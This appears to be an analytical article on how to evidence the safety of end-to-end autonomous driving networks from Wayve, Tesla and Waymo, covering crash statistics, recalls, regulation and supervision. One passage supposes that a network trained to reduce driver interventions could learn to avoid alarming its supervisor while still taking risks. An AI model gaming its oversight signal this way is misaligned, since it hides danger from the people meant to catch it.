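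It is unclear whether a separate system checks the network's path. Reuters reported that Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths. If the same network produces both the map and the path, a missed pedestrian could make both wrong. Kendall is sceptical of adding a rule-based stack, which he says often brings "the worst of both worlds" or extra cost and complexity. The rule-based guard on TransFuser v6 had drawbacks, but it raised the success rate on unfamiliar routes, where Wayve expects rules to fail.

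Kendall thinks the complaint that end-to-end networks cannot be interpreted was fair five or ten years ago but is now out of date. He calls it naive to expect engineers to trace a decision to a single line of code. That is reasonable, but a safety case needs less than that, and it would help to know whether the car would still brake if the pedestrian were removed from the images. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Nissan, a Wayve customer, called the system the "most advanced" but said it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions", Claims Journal reports. Nissan has also invested in Wayve, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

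### Generated scenarios and spoken explanations

Wayve's strongest argument for simulation is that recorded driving contains too few crashes. In Wayve's example, reported by Automotive World, American drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree. That is one tree collision in about 840 million miles, so no test fleet could record many of them.

Wayve generates driving scenes instead. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that produces matching video for several cameras at once. Engineers set the car's motion, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout. The model can also take internal values from Wayve's own driving network as input. These inputs give engineers precise control over a scene, but if the driving network has never learned to represent an unusual vehicle, scenes built from its internal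 values might leave that vehicle out.

The next version, GAIA-3, adds dangerous what-if scenes and can show the same scene as different cars' cameras would record it. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early studies found that simulated results closely mirror real driving, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. The close match to real driving would matter a great deal in a safety case if Wayve published how far simulated and real results differ in near-collisions, separately from ordinary driving. The rejection rate concerns how many generated tests are usable. Kendall lists building a simulator that closes the gap with the real world as an unsolved research problem.

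Wayve has also worked on how to judge data and tests. It developed a framework with the University of Warwick for testing driving datasets against the ODD, and a Warwick professor presented it to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, according to the university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). Wayve also supports DriveSafeAI, a British government-funded project that covers scenario generation, architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation. These projects address the right gaps, but having a method for assessing datasets does not establish the quality of the dataset used to train Wayve's driver.

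Language has a smaller role. Wayve's Lingo model can drive and also answer questions about what it finds risky. Kendall imagines engineers or regulators asking such a system why it acted as it did, but the experiments on Alpamayo and ORION show that a fluent answer may have little to do with what determined the car's actions. At the time of the interview, Wayve's public demonstrations ran the language model outside the car because existing automotive processors lacked the capacity to run it. Kendall expected Nvidia's Thor to have enough.

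### Driver assistance first

Wayve's immediate business is supervised driving. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz agreed to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years, as driving assistance for cities and motorways, not autonomy (Popa, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*). It was Wayve's third production deal for consumer cars in nine months (Musa, 2026, *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*). Nissan plans to use the software in its Elgrand van in the year ending March 2028. Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* reports that Nissan will fit a lidar so that it can later upgrade to Level 3 on motorways, which would allow drivers to look away from the road.

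Wayve also intends to supply robotaxis. Stellantis will build some of them for Uber's network, and Wayve and Uber have plans for more than ten markets. On 3 September 2026, the two companies began carrying passengers in London in what Wayve (2026) called "supervised autonomous rides". Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). If each car drove 100 miles a day, the trial would cover about 550,000 miles, roughly the average distance between crashes in the United States. That is enough to reveal frequent problems, but not to show that the cars crash less often than people do.

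Outsiders can't see Wayve's safety case, and the best public evidence about it is an undated job advert. The advert is for an engineer, independent of the product teams, to design the safety cases for Wayve's first robotaxi and driver-assistance products. This independence is sensible because it gives someone outside engineering the job of challenging the safety argument. One measure of success in the role is that a "clear and credible safety case architecture exists" for these products. Wayve may already have had one when it placed the advert, since another advert describes a safety case and a safety management system as already in use.

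### Tesla's case for one network

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software became an end-to-end system with version 12 in 2024. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that a single network, which turns camera images into vehicle controls, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The supervised version is an L2++ system, so the driver must be ready to take control instantly.

Tesla's vice president of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the reasons for this design at a computer-vision conference in October 2025. Drivers constantly make trade-offs that programmers struggle to write down, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use the oncoming lane. It is also hard to decide in advance what information perception should pass to the planner. A car should respond differently to birds about to cross the road than to birds just standing there, but an object list may not record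 the difference, just as a modular stack can lose a pedestrian's glance.

Elluswamy responded to the objection that such a network is a black box by saying that it can also produce readable outputs, including a 3D map of occupied space, road users, traffic signals and explanations in words. These outputs help engineers look for faults. To use them as safety evidence, Tesla would need intervention experiments showing that the planned path relies on the same information.

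Tesla's main public evidence is the average distance between crashes with FSD (Supervised) engaged, which it compares with the US average and with Teslas that people drive themselves. A crash counts against the software if it was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a driver who grabs the wheel at the last moment does not remove the crash from the record. But if a driver sees trouble ahead, takes over and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Drivers also choose when to use the software, and they may prefer to drive the difficult stretches themselves. Another problem with the US average is that it includes many older cars with fewer safety features.

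For supervised driving, Tesla needs to show only that the car and driver together crash less than other drivers, but for a robotaxi it has to show that the car is safe by itself. Its Austin robotaxi service started in June 2025 with a small fleet, a Tesla employee in the passenger seat and remote staff who could watch and potentially intervene. Remote staff can help a car that is stuck, but they are unlikely to react in time when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, because they first have to receive the video and notice the danger.

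Tesla's driverless record was still short a year later. In July 2026, the company confirmed that its cars had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. A fleet that crashed at the US average rate of once every 535,000 miles would have a 49% chance of covering that distance without a crash, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that Tesla's cars were safer than average. Tesla would need about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars beat that average, and many more to draw conclusions about deaths.

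### What a supervising driver can catch

Some invented numbers show why supervised miles transfer so badly. Let $e$ be the number of dangerous errors the software makes per mile and $k$ the share that the driver corrects. If every uncorrected error leads to a crash, the crash rate per mile is

$$r=e\,(1-k).$$

Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. Another makes one every 500,000 miles, but its driver has grown complacent and catches only half. Both crash once in a million miles, nearly twice as good as the US average. Without a driver, the first would crash every 10,000 miles and the second every 500,000, a fifty-fold difference that their supervised crash rates don't show.

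Counting takeovers helps to separate the two. But drivers often take over because the car is hesitant or in the wrong lane, so engineers have to work out, usually in simulation, what would have happened without the takeover. Drivers also fail to correct errors that they would make themselves. Few people would brake because their car was passing a parked van at 50 km/h, so this hazard may cause very few takeovers. Nebot and Berrio Perez list a reduced need for intervention among the goals of reinforcement learning. A network trained mainly toward that goal could learn to avoid alarming its driver but still take risks that drivers accept.

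Supervision works best against slow failures. If the car drifts toward the wrong lane or stops without reason, the driver has time to see it. Sudden failures are harder to handle because the driver must first realise that the car isn't going to react. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that normally brakes gently for a crossing, at 3 metres per second squared, should start braking 32 metres before it. Stopping with hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 12 metres. A driver who notices at once that the car hasn't braked therefore has 20 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, to respond.

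Many drivers need longer. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies gave drivers another task and a warning, so an attentive supervisor could be faster. But a network that has missed the pedestrian gives the supervisor no warning, and people are generally poor at watching a machine that almost never fails.

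Supervisors also differ. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the London cars carry trained drivers with private-hire licences, and that a Bloomberg journalist who rode in one saw the driver's hands hovering over the wheel. A Tesla owner driving home from work is unlikely to be as alert. Wayve's London results will therefore not predict how safely Nissan or Mercedes customers supervise the same software.

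Smooth rides can also mislead observers. After almost an hour in which the safety driver never touched the controls, Autocar's reporter could easily imagine a robotaxi. But at the usual 95% confidence level, an hour without a takeover is still compatible with needing one every 20 minutes on average.

### The "false summit" dispute

Waymo made its "false summit" criticism of this route from supervised to driverless cars in a company post in August 2026. It extended the objection to simulation, which it says may also obscure revealing situations. The post did not name Tesla, but Electrek read it as a rebuke to the company. Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, another developer, among the companies taking the end-to-end approach that Waymo was criticising.

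Tesla does not seem to have answered directly. Electrek says Tesla's supporters would reply that the company is close to software that works everywhere and would then quickly overtake Waymo. Electrek saw no clear evidence of this.

Wayve's Kendall accepts cameras alone for driver assistance, but he favours adding radar and a front lidar to cars without an attentive driver. He says the full set of sensors would cost less than $2,000 per car. Tesla uses cameras alone in both its supervised cars and its robotaxis.

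Waymo is right that supervised miles can't establish a driverless crash rate. But its record shows only that its own approach works, which doesn't support its stronger claim that only a purpose-built system can reach full autonomy safely. Driverless miles also can't be the only good evidence, because a company has to justify the first one with something else. Waymo itself relies heavily on simulation. Tesla and Wayve need to publish an account of how they use results from supervised driving, simulation and test tracks to predict how the car will perform without a supervisor. They could then check that prediction against a small driverless fleet.

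Independent specialists are more cautious than either side. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, which works with Wayve, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop but that he would not call one technology safer than the other. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University expects it to take at least a decade to deploy driverless cars safely across the United States.

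### Which approval rules require a safety argument

Regulatory requirements are mostly stricter for systems that operate without a supervising driver. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver remains responsible. In countries that apply it, a carmaker must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, submit its safety documentation to an audit and report serious incidents after sale. The UN regulation for driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, requires a safety case. The network Wayve supplies under its driver-assistance deals therefore has to meet lighter requirements than its robotaxis would.

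In Britain, the legal route an operator chooses affects whether its cars need a driver. Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force on 15 May 2026, along with a permit scheme for automated passenger services that allows trials without a driver. Wayve and Uber did not use the scheme for their London launch. TfL licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and stays legally responsible throughout the trip. Popa reports that by early September no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process.

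Popa concludes that the driver is there for legal reasons, not technical ones. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, blames "tech hiccups" as well as disputes inside TfL and City Hall. The two accounts are compatible, because the licence explains why the current cars need a driver but doesn't show that they would be safe without one. Full authorisation under the Act requires the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver in crash statistics.

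The United States has traditionally required the least from carmakers before they sell a vehicle. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and regulators investigate defects afterwards. Companies must report certain crashes, and states decide who may run a driverless service. A company can therefore start selling a learned driver without first showing a federal regulator why it should be safe.

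These rules focus on how the vehicle behaves and how the company manages risk. An end-to-end network can satisfy them without readable internal values if the company can support its claims another way. This is fair to new designs, but it makes the quality of the safety case and its reviewers much more important.

### Wayve and Tesla against the new concerns

In the table, "addressed" would mean a company has made a public claim and backed it with results outsiders can check. "Partly" means it has described a relevant measure without such results. The table includes slow inference, although the perception catalogue already covers it.

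| Concern | Wayve | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from the car's own actions | Partly: generated scenarios, with a general claim that they match real drives | Partly: large-scale driving with supervisors and a small driverless fleet |
| Unreadable intermediate representations | Partly: a safety map of unclear independence | Partly: decoded outputs, with no public proof that the path depends on them |
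| Hallucinated text | Partly: Kendall says more data will not be enough, but gives no error rates | Silent on error rates for its explanations |
| Free-form instructions | Silent on which requests the car should refuse | Silent |
| Untraceable pretraining data | Partly: a framework for testing datasets | Partly: recordings from its own fleet, whose origin it knows |
| Slow inference | Partly: language demonstrations run outside the car until processors improve | Silent on a guaranteed maximum delay |

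Neither company has fully addressed any of the six. The gap on instructions is the most surprising, because Wayve presents conversation with the car as a selling point. Kendall told an interviewer that a passenger who wanted a very fast commute could demand one. He also said that Wayve can distinguish assertive driving from aggressive driving in its data, which might be the basis for a limit. A supervising driver can overrule a reckless request, but the only person in a robotaxi may be the passenger who made it.

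## Records from the road: crash rates, investigations and recalls

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared driverless cars with human drivers. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

Waymo also publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about 180 crashes in which someone was hurt, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less common, with about three instead of 58. The table gives the number of injury crashes per million miles.

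| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the human rate.

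### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for them. If 68% of these crashes are reported, the true number is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the recorded number. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries, where the reduction is larger.

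Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi fleet's rate is based on its own crashed cars, so Waymo compares it with the national rate of crashed vehicles. By Waymo's figures, the national average for 2022 was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The commonly quoted average is one crash every 535,000 miles, but the fairer comparison for a single fleet is about one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles. Using that figure would cut the crash-free distance Tesla needs to beat the average from 1.6 million miles to about 0.9 million.

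Critics can fairly object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the objection about old cars with insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because nobody has a good count of the miles they drive.

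Other gaps are harder to judge. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It counts a crash only if something touches its car, so it would leave out a crash between two other cars swerving around a badly stopped robotaxi. Human drivers' crashes are counted the same way in police data. Waymo's cars sometimes travel with nobody inside to injure, but crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened also fell by 82%, so empty cars can't explain much of the difference.

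The IIHS researchers counted crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The type of crash counted may partly explain the large gap between the San Francisco result and Waymo's figure of a 90% reduction there. In an earlier Waymo comparison over 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), injury crashes were 80% less frequent but police-reported crashes only 55% less frequent. Waymo's advantage therefore seems smaller for minor collisions.

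The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

At least one of the remaining pedestrian crashes closely resembles the parked-van example. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so the car had reasons to slow down before the child was visible. A careful investigation would therefore consider the car's approach speed as well as how quickly it braked.

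### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and cannot count dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Both omissions matter for the main failures of 2026.

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone. Five cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help its cars detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo gives this chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The company decided on the recall on 8 June, began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and filed the report on 2 July.

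The problem continued after the new software. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

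Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway service in California.

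Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control. Both covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) says the second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. A separate object detector offers little protection against this kind of error.

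### What the recalls show about causes

The other two recalls came earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers cars that drove past stopped school buses, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns flooded roads.

| Recall | What the cars did | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | The fault affected software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release |
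| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping | The car could detect the water, so its response was at fault |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and drove at speed | The software gave other hazards too much priority, failed to recognise the closure, or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes again | Waymo had no final fix in late November |
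| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | No public explanation of which part failed |

Learned networks almost certainly contributed to all of these decisions, because Waymo's current system uses them to interpret the road and generate the path. But they were not necessarily the source of each fault. A closure missing from the map, a badly chosen rule or a failure in the separate checking layer could have contributed. Waymo left the cause field blank in its July report on the construction zones and didn't identify the failed component when describing the defect.

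That description also leaves unclear whether the fault was in perception or planning, a distinction that engineers following ISO 21448 would make. The output insufficiency was in perception if the car failed to recognise the construction zone, but in planning if it recognised the zone and gave another hazard higher priority. The remedy addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, giving construction zones higher priority and lowering the car's speed when it detects that it might be in one. This was sensible, but it means that outsiders cannot work out the cause from the fix.

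Waymo's checking layer did not prevent these entries, although the company says the layer tests paths against traffic law. A closed lane may contain nothing to hit, so a collision check alone would accept a path through it. The layer would also have to detect that cones had closed the lane. Safe2Drive's planners had similar trouble in simulated work zones, so a weakness in learned driving is plausible here, but those planners were much simpler than Waymo's system.

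Outsiders also cannot tell how much the June update helped. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the November filing lists 11 cases of cars entering closed lanes. Judging the update would require comparing the share of closures that cars entered before and after it. Without the number of closures Waymo's cars encountered, even a large improvement would be hard to distinguish from none.

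### Investigations of Tesla

On 9 October 2025, NHTSA announced an investigation of about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua story reposted by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crash reports, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. A year earlier, NHTSA had begun investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility.

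These cars had supervising drivers, so each crash probably involved both a software failure and a driver's failure to correct it. Tesla says its network can output traffic signals in a readable form, so its engineers could check whether the network had identified the light as red when the car entered the junction. If it had, the failure was probably in how the network used that information; otherwise, they would look first at perception.

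Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three further deadly crashes in heavily redacted federal records. "Engaged" means the software was on, which doesn't establish that it caused the crash. Autopilot is an older product, separate from FSD, so a record that could refer to either is weak evidence about end-to-end driving.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes, for an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA will use the review to decide whether to grant the petition, and opening it is not a finding that the cars speed.

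NHTSA opened the other case, described in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on 3 September, the day Tesla started commercial service in Austin with a car that has no steering wheel or brake pedal. The regulator is examining how Tesla decided that the Cybercab meets federal vehicle standards, including whether some of them apply to it. The case concerns the vehicle's design more than the quality of the driving network.

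The crash reports that operators of driverless cars file with NHTSA can reveal particular failures, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage for the same period. Tesla had confirmed 380,000 unsupervised miles by July 2026, which is too few to compare rates of serious injury or death.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of driverless and human crashes, such as the share of each that happen in a particular way, which doesn't require mileage data. The comparison can include every company that reports crashes, and it can help engineers identify a type of crash that deserves attention. But a company could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and ten times as many of them.

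### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are rare enough that even Waymo has too few miles. If a fleet has a constant death rate of $\lambda$ per mile and deaths are independent, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

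As human driving gets safer, a fleet must drive farther without a death to show that its death rate is lower. NHTSA (2026) estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. A fleet would need about 252 million miles without a death to show a lower rate than in 2024, and about 273 million to show a lower rate than in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require about 294 million miles.

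Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the distance required. But Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, and it says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. At the 2025 rate, one death would raise the required distance to about 431 million miles, and two would raise it to about 572 million. Since Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, a death would count even if another driver ran into a stopped robotaxi.

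A fleet twice as safe as the average American driver would have only a 22% chance of covering 273 million miles without a death, so a good system could easily fail this test. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for robotaxis, because it includes rural roads and freeways as well as city streets.

Serious injuries offer stronger evidence for now. The fleet had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. It would be surprising if such a fleet caused more deaths than human drivers, though it could if its rare crashes were unusually severe.

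The formula's assumption of independence is also questionable. The 13 construction-zone entries that Waymo dated in its July filing happened on only three days, because several cars running the same software met the same closure and made the same mistake. Human drivers can also copy each other's mistakes, but they don't all share one neural network. A single unfamiliar road layout could endanger many robotaxis within hours, so a long record without a death is less reassuring for a robotaxi fleet than for the same number of independent drivers.

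### Does the evidence survive retraining?

The 3/n calculation also assumes that the same system drove all $n$ miles. Waymo combines miles from every release, arguing that most of them are recent and that separating them by release would leave too few for a comparison. Researchers similarly combine data from several makes of automatic emergency braking. Combining data is a reasonable way to measure a technology's overall effect, but a buyer or regulator wants to know about the version in the car today.

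An update on 20 August 2025 apparently introduced the fault behind the school-bus recall, so miles driven before that date could not have revealed it. The affected cars hit nobody while passing stopped buses, so the fault did not appear in the crash rate afterwards either. After retraining a whole network, engineers have no module boundaries they can use to narrow down which behaviour might have changed.

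A large fleet can quickly replace some of the lost evidence. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and it covered about 100 million more in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a version used for 11 weeks, as the one with the school-bus fault was, would drive about 43 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 162 injury crashes, while Waymo would have about 29 at its past rate. That difference would be enough to show that a release is much safer than the average driver.

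Driving 43 million miles is not enough to rule out that a new release is substantially less safe than the last one. If Waymo ran both releases side by side for 43 million miles each, and the old one had 29 injury crashes, the new one would need about 46 before the difference clearly exceeded chance. The new release could therefore have a 50% higher injury crash rate without the comparison clearly showing it. There would be almost no evidence about deaths, because 43 million miles without a death are compatible with a rate more than six times the human average.

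A company that wants to count miles driven by an old network as evidence for a new one has to show that the new network is no more dangerous in the ways that matter. New driving can't show this for deaths, because ruling out even a 10% increase over the human rate would take about 2.7 billion miles in which none of the additional deaths occurred.

The best substitute is to run both networks through the same closed-loop scenes, including every known failure, and to examine each scene in which the new one drives worse. A better average score is not enough, because the new network could score higher overall and still have started passing school buses. The company should also show that the same tests predicted how earlier releases behaved on the road. If the tests missed the school-bus fault, the company would need to explain why they would catch the next fault. It could then install the new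 release in a small part of the fleet and decide in advance which events would make it withdraw the software.

Waymo's safety record from before an update is still some evidence that the updated system is safe. The company's sensors, tests and operating rules have produced safe releases before, which makes another one more likely. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the new network is to its predecessors and how often past updates introduced faults. Waymo could help outsiders judge this by publishing its crash and violation rates by release.

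### Separating the network from the service

Waymo's record reflects its complete service. Its cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, remote staff can give them information about a confusing scene, and the company decides where they may drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's cars limited because they use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. This makes it harder to predict how the cars would drive elsewhere, but passengers in the mapped cities have less reason to object to the restriction.

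Waymo's recalls show how closely these parts work together. The construction-zone remedy combined new software with better advance information about planned closures and more help from remote staff. In the flooding recall, Waymo described the affected system as the one in use before "operational changes" on 20 April 2026. Both remedies could reduce dangerous events without improving the network's driving. Keeping the cars off freeways is even more effective because it prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes at all.

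Waymo's low crash rate does not prove that its mixture of separate networks and joint training is safer than Tesla's single network, because the two services also differ in sensors, maps, staff, streets and experience, any of which could explain a difference in crashes. A company could isolate the effect of the learning method by giving two networks the same sensors and checking layer, then assigning them at random to cars on the same routes. With a fleet of Waymo's size, this test would reveal any large difference in injury crashes within months.
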